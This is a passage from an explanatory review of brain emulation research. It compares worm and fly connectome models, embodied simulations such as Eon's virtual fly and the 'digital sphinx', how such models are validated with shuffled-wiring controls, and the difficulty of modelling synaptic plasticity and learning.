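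The model's errors also suggest what it is missing. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by switching off another inhibitory neuron, but in the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a neuron that flies need for normal feeding. The model does not include neuropeptides, and when Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene for processing them in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron had been silenced.

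Changing synapse strength by 30% in either direction lowered overall accuracy from 91% to 85% or 88%, and changing the strength of inhibition by half lowered it to 88% or 89%. Whether synapses excite or inhibit mattered more. Making glutamate excite neurons instead of inhibiting them eliminated the inhibitory effects of bitter taste and Ir94e, and raised the false positive rate in the screen from 1% to 16%. Researchers cannot yet tell which glutamate synapses excite and which inhibit across a whole brain.

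The 91% and 95% figures cover a few circuits for feeding and grooming, whereas researchers have distinguished more than 100 behavioural states in flies. The figures therefore don't measure how faithfully the model copies a fly. Each run simulates one second. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they warn that the timing may also be wrong. They tested their predictions on different flies from the one that supplied the connectome. Good results therefore show that the model captures circuits common to the species, but don't show whether it copies one individual.

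### Adding a task to the wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues assumed less about individual neurons and instead gave their model a task. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 1.5 million connections. These neurons mostly signal with graded voltages, not spikes. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and through how many synapses. The unknown values were each cell type's resting voltage and response time, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. Because all cells of a type share the same values, only 734 had to be found.

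To find them, the researchers played short film clips to the model's light-sensing cells and trained the model to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point of the image. A small extra network translated the model's activity into these estimates, but it received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

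The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some neurons in the visual system respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Together, the ten versions predicted the correct preference for all 32 cell types where it was known, and the single best version did so for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the neurons that respond to movement in particular directions.

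The model needed both the real wiring and training on the task to predict activity well. When it had the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, it still predicted preferences for bright or dark fairly well, but not preferences for direction. It predicted activity poorly when it was trained on the task but given only a rough map of which cell types connect. It also failed when the researchers merged all excitatory cell types into one and all inhibitory types into another, which is close to the simplification in Shiu and colleagues' model. Cell types apparently matter more for detecting motion than for deciding whether a taste triggers feeding.

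Training a model on a task works well for motion detection because researchers agree on what the circuit is for, but much of the human brain has no single obvious task.

Both models date from 2024, and others have since extended them. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes joining the two models and connecting them to a simulated body. It also cites 2025 work by Pugliese and colleagues, who activated neurons one after another in a computational model to predict what the fly's descending neurons do. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. The male connectome includes the nerve cord, so modellers can use it to follow these commands further towards the muscles.

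### Why the same wiring fits several models

All 50 versions of the visual model had the same wiring and had learned the same task, but they didn't all work the same way. In a real fly, T4c neurons respond to upward movement. They did the same in one group of versions, but responded to downward movement in a second group and to neither direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error of the group that matched the fly was less than half a percent lower than that of the reversed group. The reversal came from two types of input neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, whose preferences for bright and dark had swapped.

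One measurement is enough to choose between these groups. Mi4 and Mi9 also came out right when the researchers kept only the versions with the right direction for T4c. So researchers can learn a lot about unrecorded neurons from a few recordings, provided the wiring tightly links those neurons to the recorded ones.

Recordings can leave the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose neuron C receives input from A and B, which always fire together during the recording. If C's total response is 4 units, A and B could be contributing 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 5 and −1. Recording for longer doesn't help if A and B keep firing together. But researchers can measure A's contribution directly by stimulating A alone and recording C's response.

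A whole brain has many thousands of such ambiguities, and feedback loops make them worse. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameter values, even when the connectome is complete. Perturbation experiments, which switch chosen neurons on or off, push the circuit into states it would not reach on its own. They also let researchers fit the inputs and outputs of neurons with much less data.

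Measuring how strongly each neuron in the fly brain affects every other is difficult because it takes so many experiments. There are almost 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) proposes using the connectome to choose which pairs to test, and calls the resulting map of effects the "effectome". Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so if neurons without synapses between them have little direct effect on each other, about 2 million pairs remain. Based on the wiring, the paper also predicts that activity will stay largely within small independent groups of neurons, which would let researchers study one group at a time.

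Results from worms suggest that synapses alone would not be a sufficient guide. Randi and colleagues stimulated single neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also influenced each other through chemicals released outside synapses. A search restricted to connected pairs would miss some of these effects. If they are common in larger brains, the saving will be smaller than ten-thousandfold.

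### Testing a model, from weak tests to strong ones

The weakest test is whether a model produces recognisable behaviour. In September 2026, people posted videos of simulated fly brains, built from the male fly connectome, playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a complete loop from sensation through the brain to movement. One seemed to play the music game Beat Saber, but its creator said it was overtrained on a single track and failed on others. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced the behaviour, and almost any network might have worked in place of the connectome.

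Predicting neural activity that the model has never seen is a stricter test. The main public benchmark for this is ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025. It contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, held still while researchers showed it moving patterns, flashes and other images under nine conditions. A model receives a stretch of past activity and forecasts what comes next. Immer and colleagues trained a network directly on the video of the brain, without first separating it into neurons. The network did better than methods that use one trace per neuron when given a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when given a longer one. In a condition left out of training, it forecast the next frame better than later frames. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

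A model could score well on ZAPBench without being an emulation. The networks tested so far have no wiring diagram, so they are simulations in the sense defined earlier. The recordings also contain only about one frame a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons in the fish, so a model could forecast them well and still get the spikes wrong. Other researchers are reconstructing the wiring of the same fish. When they finish, modellers can check whether the wiring improves the forecasts.

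A smaller zebrafish study has already used wiring to predict activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from their 75,000 synapses. The model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, and the researchers checked these predictions against earlier recordings from 20 other fish.

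Perturbation is a stronger test than forecasting because it shows whether the model's parts affect each other correctly. A forecasting network can learn that two neurons are active together without representing which one drives the other. If an experimenter silences one of them, the forecast is likely to fail, while an accurate emulation should change as the animal does. Shiu and colleagues ran tests of this kind in their light-activation and silencing experiments, but they mostly recorded only whether the proboscis extended. A more demanding test would compare the size and timing of the response in many neurons at once.

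Passing any of these tests is stronger evidence if the same model fails with the wrong wiring. Shiu and colleagues randomly reassigned the connection strengths in their model, keeping the overall distribution the same. Sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. This rules out the possibility that any network with a similar distribution of strengths would respond to sugar. The comparison favored the real wiring, though, because the researchers had used it to tune the model on this response. A fairer test would retune each shuffled network and then score it on all 164 predictions.

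### Scales and minimum standards

Zanichelli and colleagues also try to rate models on common scales. Four scales describe a model's outputs: how complex its behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality it shows, whether it copes with situations unlike those used to build it, and how long it can learn for. Seven more describe how it is built. They scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none did well on all ten. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes 12 landmark models as generally strong on connectivity but weak on behavioural validation.

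The table below compares the requirements for a minimal emulation, listed earlier, with the highest levels on the seven scales. The last column shows where the model of Shiu and colleagues falls on the same scales.

| Dimension | Minimal emulation | Top of the scale | Shiu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | accurate connectome | accurate connectome | accurate connectome |
| Neurons included | about the whole brain | about the whole body | about 91% of the brain |
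| Cell types | some diversity | diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | excitatory and inhibitory only |
| Neuron model | point neurons | compartments | point neurons |
| Timing | scale of spikes | microseconds or faster | scale of spikes |
| Plasticity | no requirement | full, including growth and loss of synapses | none |
| Neuromodulation | no requirement | several interacting systems with feedback | none |

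Even the best-known fly model is therefore a borderline case. It meets the 90% threshold for a whole brain but not the web edition's 95%. It divides neurons into excitatory and inhibitory, which is the most basic level on the scale for cell types, one step below "some diversity". The visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues has far more diverse cell types, but it covers only part of the brain and doesn't simulate spikes.

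Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation. Such an emulation needs neurons with several compartments, non-neuronal cells, interacting neuromodulators, connections that grow and disappear, and a virtual body. No existing model meets this standard. Like the minimal criteria, it lists what a model must include but doesn't specify what results the model must produce.

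In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour matches that of the original individual or of a typical brain. They doubt that a single score can capture this, because different people will care about different parts of the match. They expect several versions of an emulation to be available, with different strengths and costs.

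Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it was drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads and would ask others for comments. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, co-wrote the 2025 report and holds shares in Eon. Several of the standards for judging fly models therefore come from people who build them. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a good reason to want outsiders to run tests.

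## What worm and fly emulations have done, and for how long

Most public demonstrations of brain emulation are embodied models, in which a brain model controls a simulated body in simulated surroundings. A body lets researchers test how sensing guides movement and how movement changes what is sensed. It also makes success harder to interpret, because much of the behaviour can come from software other than the brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024) describes a virtual fly that has no connectome but walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial neural network trained on videos of real flies. If a virtual fly with a connectome walks equally well, its walking alone is weak evidence that the connectome contributes to the behaviour.

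### Simulated worms

OpenWorm began in 2011 as an open international collaboration. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described the project's modular design, which lets researchers replace one part of the model without rebuilding the rest. By the time of a 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, the project had connected c302, software for building models of the worm's nervous system, to Sibernetic, a simulation of its soft body in a fluid or gel.

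The simulated neurons drove the muscles, but the body sent no signals back, so the worm could crawl but couldn't react to anything it touched or smelled. Following chemical trails, seeking a preferred temperature and learning all remained future goals, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

The project was short of data from the start. In 2011 researchers could not yet track and record large numbers of neurons in a moving worm. The 1986 wiring diagram also combined tissue from five animals, including a larva and a male, so a model built on it could represent the species but not an individual worm.

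BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in Beijing published in December 2024, added the missing feedback. The simulated worm senses the concentration of food around it. A network of compartment models, with pieces shorter than 2 micrometres and 14 types of ion channel, turns this input into signals for 96 muscles. The muscles bend the body, which pushes against the simulated fluid and moves the worm to where the food concentration is different. The worm follows a zigzag path towards the food, as real worms do.

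Accounts of BAAIWorm's size differ. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons in the network and list extending it to all 302 as future work. If the more specific figure of 136 is right, the network covers 45% of the worm's neurons, half the share required by the 90% rule for a whole-brain model.

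BAAIWorm is one of the few embodied models with a numerical score for its neural activity. The team adjusted the network's connections until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. They then compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in the model with those in the recordings, and found a mean squared error of 0.076. This is a typical error of about 0.28 per pair on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to mistake a weak correlation for none. Because of the earlier tuning, the score measures how well the model was fitted to the recordings more than how well it predicts anything new.

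When the team removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' fibres from the model, activity changed across the network and the worm moved forward less well. The network therefore contributes to the movement, though only matching experiments on real worms could show that it does so as a real worm's network does. The body simulation runs in real time, at 30 frames a second. Neither account gives the speed of the neural network or the length of a run.

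*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes another embodied worm simulation, modWorm, which uses the complete connectome. Its seven modules cover processes such as muscle activation and feedback from the body's surroundings. The simulated worm moves forwards or backwards depending on the stimulus, and well-timed stimuli make it turn or avoid something. It has a wider range of behaviour than BAAIWorm. But Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, although the C. elegans genome encodes more than 300 of them.

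### Eon's fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that follows a taste towards food, stops to clean simulated dust off its antennae, then walks on and starts to eat. The company's announcement, which Human Progress reprinted in part, called the fly the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action.

The company's technical account is more cautious and describes the fly as an integration of published components. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, with the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, whose shape comes from an X-ray scan. As Eon Systems explains, the system repeats four steps:

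1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Food activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons and motor neurons and translates it into simple commands, such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers turn the commands into joint movements, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

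A signal in the brain model takes 1.8 milliseconds to cross each synapse, so it can cross eight synapses before the body responds. Eon says this exchange between the brain model and the body may be too slow for some behaviours.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's fly uses DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, oDN1 for forward speed, aDN1 for grooming and very few others, plus the motor neuron MN9 for feeding. The developers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg controllers are slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's, trained separately to imitate walking flies. The brain model therefore influences when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but not how it coordinates its legs.

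Vision has little effect on what the fly does, and Eon calls it "decorative" for now. Approaching objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the developers had not yet given the body an escape response. The fly does not learn or get hungry. Eon's account gives no run length or speed for the emulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had not released the code that connects the brain to the body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how its author, annoyed by this, rebuilt part of the system from Eon's description in about three days.

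Eon's announcement gives the size of the brain as "more than 125,000" neurons, while its technical account gives about 140,000. The lower figure matches the published model, for which Shiu and colleagues reported 127,400 neurons, and the higher one matches the connectome the model comes from, which has about 140,000. Unless Eon has since added neurons, its fly runs on about 127,400, not counting the separate visual model.

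### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Within weeks, a group at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model, described in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). They connected the worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly. The body's 148 sensors measured the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles were changing. Software mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network then used the output of the worm's motor neurons to control the 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

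The researchers trained only this last network, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded movements that resembled those of real flies. The combination walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

The experiment shows that a trained network between the brain and the legs can produce good walking even when the brain model is completely wrong for the body. The walking of Eon's fly therefore does not by itself show that its brain model is accurate. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who helped build both the visual model and Janelia's virtual fly, said that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Without published details, he said, it was unclear whether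 Eon's model was more accurate than a random network.

The objection is weaker for the fly's choice between behaviours. In the sphinx, the trained network had to find a use for the worm's motor neurons, whatever they did. Eon instead assigned each neuron to the behaviour that experiments on real flies had linked it to. If the brain model were badly wrong, sugar might activate the grooming neurons, and the fly would clean itself instead of eating. Its sensible responses are therefore some evidence for the brain model, but Shiu and colleagues had already collected most of that evidence without giving the model a body. Eon could test the model more directly by shuffling its wiring, leaving everything else unchanged and checking whether the fly still finds food and grooms, but it has not published such a test.

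Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted part of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The sphinx experiment also lacks a control. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's connectome, but they didn't try one. In comments that accompany *The digital sphinx*, reviewers asked for this test. One of them pointed out that worm circuits and the circuits behind a fly's walking can both produce rhythms, so the trained network might have converted a worm rhythm into steps. The same reviewer suspected that the same approach would be harder with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

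Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran controls of this kind on a related system called FlyGM. They used the fly's brain connectome as the layout of a trainable controller and adjusted the properties of each neuron until a simulated fly could walk, turn and fly. In the hardest turning test, the fly's orientation was off by an average of 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 degrees when they shuffled the connections and 13.9 degrees when they used an ordinary neural network with more parameters. The real wiring improved control, but a controller with shuffled connections could also be trained to walk.

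FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, a change that made the model by Shiu and colleagues much worse. FlyGM still beat the other networks when Jin and colleagues removed the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Training can evidently compensate for errors that should disqualify an emulation, so trained models are useful for controlling bodies but are poor tests of whether the biology is right.

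### Flies playing computer games

Within two weeks of the male fly map's release in September 2026, hobbyists had connected it to Minecraft, Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. Gizmodo (2026) reports that in Alex Wormuth's version of Doom, each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and software maps the resulting activity to the game's controls. A fly has no neurons for playing Doom, so the programmer has to decide how its neural activity controls the game.

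When the player takes damage, Wormuth's software stimulates two dopamine neurons. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes this as a form of reinforcement learning. Dopamine helps real flies learn by changing the strength of particular synapses. A simulated fly can learn from this stimulation only if the programmer has also written a rule for those changes. Wormuth's announcement left open whether the fly would learn.

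Jessica Paquette's Mario jumped and repeatedly walked into walls. In the Minecraft version by Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, game events are the input, and the simulated activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), participants made clear that the flies were computations based on biological data, not uploaded minds.

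Mineault found that few of these demonstrations completed the loop from sensation to movement, and noted that the overtrained Beat Saber fly also made little use of what it saw. He thought the demonstrations were good publicity for neuroscience and might lead to real research, but that getting an intact connectome to sense and act on its own was still a research problem. Researchers have since made progress on it.

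### Adding the nerve cord

Eon's fly needs separate walking controllers partly because its connectome stops at the neck. The circuits that coordinate a real fly's legs are below the neck, in the ventral nerve cord. Guan, Zhao and colleagues modeled those circuits in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026), using the same male map as the game demonstrations. The model has 10,173 neurons and no body. Its only input is a constant signal to two descending neurons that make real flies walk forward, and its output is the activity of the leg motor neurons.

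The researchers used the synapse counts as connection strengths, without training them. They adjusted only three network-wide settings: the overall strength of the connections, the relative strength of inhibition, and the strength of the input. They tuned every rewired network in the same way, which Shiu and colleagues had not done in their shuffling test.

Each leg joint has muscles that bend it and muscles that straighten it, and the two groups have to alternate when a fly walks. Guan and colleagues scored this alternation from 1 for perfect alternation to −1 for muscles that are active together, and averaged the score over 20 pairs of muscle groups. A pair scored zero if either group's activity barely varied.

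Rhythm was easy to produce, and 19 of 40 rewired networks could reach a stronger rhythm than the real wiring could. But on alternation, the real network scored 0.31 and no rewired network exceeded 0.15. A second connectome of a male nerve cord gave the same result with lower scores, 0.17 for the real wiring and at most 0.08 for the rewired networks. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscle groups, the legs kept their rhythm but lost the alternation. This fits the reviewer's suspicion about the sphinx. Many kinds of network can produce a rhythm, so a convincing test has to measure something more specific.

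A score of 0.31 is still far from perfect alternation. Only 9 of the 20 pairs contributed to it, and the effect was strong in both connectomes only at the joint between the leg and the body. The score compares the real wiring with altered wiring, so it doesn't measure how closely the model's steps match those of a living fly.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far of a connectome in a body, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They turned the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord by Bates and colleagues into a network of 172,433 point neurons, with all settings taken unchanged from the model by Shiu and colleagues. Smells and approaching objects activate sensory neurons, the activity spreads through the brain and nerve cord, and the firing of the leg motor neurons sets how the simulated legs step. A fixed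 rule still supplies the stepping pattern, which only allows forward walking. The rule for turning also directly uses the activity of some brain neurons.

Minnick and colleagues placed 20 simulated flies, each with different random inputs, in nine arenas with obstacles and 32 odour sources in total. The flies with the real wiring reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the flies reached 18%. A random walk at the same speed would have reached 7%. Flies that replayed the leg commands from successful runs with their senses switched off reached 2%, so the successful flies were responding to their surroundings and not just repeating a useful sequence of steps. Eon's fly lacks this kind of experimental control. The two systems use the same neuron model but different maps and interfaces, so the result makes it more plausible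 that Eon's brain model matters, but doesn't prove it.

The same work also shows how inaccurate such a model can be while still finding its way. Before putting the network in a body, the researchers wrote down what 15 known pathways ought to do and then tested them. Seven passed fully. The failures and partial successes point to several kinds of missing information:

- **Synapse strength.** In the new map, MN9 stayed silent when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, the rate used to tune the original model, and fired only twice a second when the input doubled. The new map has about 207 synapses per neuron, compared with about 360 in the older one, which may be part of the reason.
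- **Gap junctions.** In a real fly, the giant fibre sets off an escape jump partly through electrical connections that the map does not include. The signal reached the jump muscle's motor neuron only after the researchers added a connection on each side equivalent to at least 104 synapses.
- **Background activity.** Activating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side, which would turn the simulated body the wrong way. With some random background activity in the network, the effect reversed and matched real flies, though it narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.
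- **Signs of synapses.** Any odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, which help flies to remember odours. In real flies the figure is 5–10%. One cause was a large neuron that inhibits Kenyon cells in real flies but that the prediction software had labelled as excitatory. Correcting for it by silencing the labelled half of the pair lowered the figure only to 61%, whereas weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its strength brought it to about 7%.

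With its original settings, the model was off by roughly a factor of ten in how many of these cells respond to a smell. Watching the fly reach its food would not reveal this error.

Other models of the whole fly nervous system are appearing quickly. *The cyborg fly* (2026) cites at least two more from the same year. The title of one lists both behaviours that emerge from the connectome and behaviours that do not.

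### The systems side by side

Dashes in the table mark missing figures or comparisons.

| System | What goes in | What the connectome part computes | What other software supplies | What comes out | Run length and speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm, 2018 | no feedback from the body | activity of worm neurons, in simple or detailed versions | soft body in fluid | basic crawling | – | movements of real worms |
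| BAAIWorm, 2024 | food concentration | voltages in 136 detailed neurons | muscles, body, fluid | zigzag path to food | length not given; body runs in real time | recorded activity; versions with parts removed |
| modWorm | touch and other stimuli | activity across the complete worm connectome | muscles, body, posture feedback | forward and backward movement, turns | – | versions with neurons removed |
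| Jin and colleagues' FlyGM, 2026 | body sensors, vision, target path | trained signals passed along the brain's wiring | trained input and output networks | walking, turning, flight | walking shown for hundreds of milliseconds; slower per step than an ordinary network | shuffled, random and ordinary networks |
| Eon's fly, March 2026 | taste, dust, vision | spikes in about 127,400 neurons | hand-set links, trained walking controllers | walking to food, grooming, feeding | neither published | no control published |
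| Digital sphinx, 2026 | 148 body sensors, mixed at random | graded activity in 302 worm neurons | trained network that drives the legs | realistic fly walking | neither given | walking of real flies; no random network |
| Game demonstrations, September 2026 | game frames or events | activity based on about 166,700 neurons | links to game controls, sometimes trained | game actions | – | – |
| Guan and colleagues' leg model, 2026 | constant signal to two neurons | firing rates in 10,173 neurons | none; there is no body | alternating leg signals | 60 seconds, with a continuation to 300; speed – | 40 rewired networks |
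| Minnick and colleagues' fly, 2026 | odours, approaching objects | spikes in 172,433 neurons | body, stepping pattern, turning rule | search for odour sources | 180 runs with the real wiring; speed – | rewired and damaged networks, random walk, senses off |

### How long the match lasts

A model could keep running long after it has stopped resembling the animal it emulates. The leg model's coordination persisted for minutes, which shows that its activity is stable, but nobody compared those minutes with the same period in a living fly, so how long the model stayed faithful is unknown.

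To measure how long an emulation stays faithful, researchers would start a model in the same state as a real animal, give both the same input and record when they diverge. The closest available result comes from forecasts of worm activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues, who trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks could predict the next 20 to 30 time steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or roughly 14 to 21 seconds. Extending this to 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Because these networks are simulations, their forecasts don't directly show how long an emulation would stay faithful.

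The available recordings also limit what anyone could test. One of the larger worm datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, recorded in 16-minute sessions at under two frames a second. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers could therefore currently check even a perfect worm emulation against only minutes of neural activity, and for only about half of the worm's neurons.

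On the evidence up to late 2026, connectome models can reproduce several simple behaviours typical of worms and flies, in runs lasting from under a second to a few minutes. Their neural activity matches the real animals' in some circuits and differs greatly in others. No one has measured how long any of the embodied systems stays faithful to the real animal, or shown that any of them copies a particular individual.

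## Learning and memory: how long a copy would stay faithful

Most of the worm and fly models described so far have fixed synapses, so nothing that happens to the simulated animal has a lasting effect on it. A living brain keeps changing, so even a copy made from a perfect scan would gradually diverge from the original person if it changed in the wrong way or not at all.

### Four timescales of change

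| What changes | How fast | Included in current models? | What an emulation lacks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages and spikes | milliseconds | yes, usually with point neurons | any activity at all |
| Synapses, briefly, after recent spikes | up to a few seconds | in some detailed models | a different response to the tenth spike of a burst than to the first |
| Synapses, lastingly, after experience | minutes to hours | rarely, and at a few chosen synapses | new lasting memories and skills |
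| Which neurons connect | mostly days to weeks | rarely, if ever | new connections |

Researchers understand firing best, although they don't yet know how much detail a model of a human neuron needs.

Short-term plasticity also has workable equations. In a common model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, each synapse has a store of neurotransmitter that every spike partly uses up. If each spike uses half of what is left, and a burst arrives too quickly for the store to refill, the fourth spike has an eighth of the effect of the first. A second variable can make each spike release a larger share than the last, so some synapses grow stronger during a burst. In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, by contrast, every spike has the same effect. A frozen emulation can include short-term plasticity because these changes fade by themselves.

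Long-term plasticity is harder to model. A popular rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the upstream neuron fires just before the downstream one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. Rules like this reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in fixed patterns, but nobody knows how well they describe the brain's irregular activity in everyday life.

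Some learning can't be reproduced by a rule that covers only milliseconds. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, gives the example of taste aversion in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely explanation in 2015. A new taste starts two molecular processes in certain cortical neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could not make sense of the data. Byrnes suspects that something similar makes it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday. This is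 a guess, but if it is right, leaving the mechanism out could make an emulation worse at research.

Some lasting changes may also happen outside synapses. Many receptors respond to a neurotransmitter by starting chains of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than by letting ions through. These reactions can switch genes on or off, or even alter the plasticity rules. Byrnes thinks human learning takes place mainly at synapses, but what neurons store in the cell nucleus is too important to ignore. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* pointed out that worms reset their preferred temperature by adjusting signals inside a neuron, which takes several hours and requires new proteins. A scan that recorded every synapse but not these internal states could miss part of what the brain had learned.

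Changes in the wiring itself are the least understood. Zanichelli and colleagues think the rules behind these changes may be as important as the map, but that the field still largely can't track them. Their scale for how long a model can learn runs from seconds through days to years. An emulated researcher who worked on one problem for a month would need to be near the top of that scale.

### Why the update rules are hard to measure

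To learn an update rule, researchers need many examples in which a neuron of a known type, in a known state, receives certain inputs and is later in a new state. Ideally, they would image the same synapse in detail before and after the animal learns something. But scanning destroys the tissue, so they can image each synapse only once.

Researchers can repeatedly measure neurons grown in a dish, though conditions there are artificial. They can also grow many similar neurons, stimulate them in the same way, and destroy them at different times to examine them. This shows how such neurons change on average, provided they were similar enough at the start. Scans of a whole living brain don't help much, because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules for how neurons change could produce the same average.

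The 2026 memo that divides emulation into scanning and functionalization gives rough estimates of what such a programme would cost, made with help from the AI model Claude. Growing a neuron, stimulating it, preserving it and reading out its molecules would cost about $30 to $100 per measurement. Simulating the molecules in a small part of a neuron instead would cost about $20,000 to $2 million per run on current hardware.

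| Number of measurements | Cost with real neurons | Cost with molecular simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about $5 million | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 1 million | about $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion | – |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion | – |

A simulation records every molecule at every moment, while an experiment gives only one end point, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments. Experiments still look cheaper for now, but they take time because neurons need one to three months to mature before testing.

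The biggest uncertainty is how many measurements are necessary. If each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its surroundings, a million might be enough. That would cover, for example, 1,000 types of neuron, each tested with 10 patterns of input, in 10 chemical environments and at 10 points in time. If the result also depends on 10 possible histories of earlier activity and 10 kinds of neighbouring cell, the number rises to 100 million. Learning the rules would then cost more than the memo's optimistic estimate of $4 billion for the microscopes needed to scan a human brain.

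Most of this work might only need to be done once. The memo assumes that people differ mainly in their wiring, so rules worked out once would apply to everyone with small adjustments. But genes also affect how people learn, so emulating each new person might require some new experiments.

### Fly models that learn

In 2026 several people added learning to whole-brain fly models. They chose the mushroom body, a brain region where biologists already knew a good deal about how learning changes synapses. Each smell activates a small share of the region's Kenyon cells. If dopamine arrives at the same time as a smell, it weakens the synapses from those cells to the output neurons that make the fly approach the smell.

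Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, built this rule into the model by Shiu and colleagues. Only 18,674 connections could change, all of them between Kenyon cells and output neurons. In each training trial, a connection lost a share of its original strength equal to

0.000005 × (Kenyon cell's firing rate) × (dopamine neurons' firing rate)

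If the Kenyon cell fires 50 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times, the connection loses 2.5% per trial. It recovers 1% of its total loss so far after each trial. After 30 trials, the net loss is about 64%.

The model learned in thirty trials. The approach neurons' response to the punished smell fell from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, while responses to two other smells changed little. With the rule switched off, the model did not learn. Asis then trained the same simulated brain on a second smell. It learned this one 85.5% as well as an untrained brain would have, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first.

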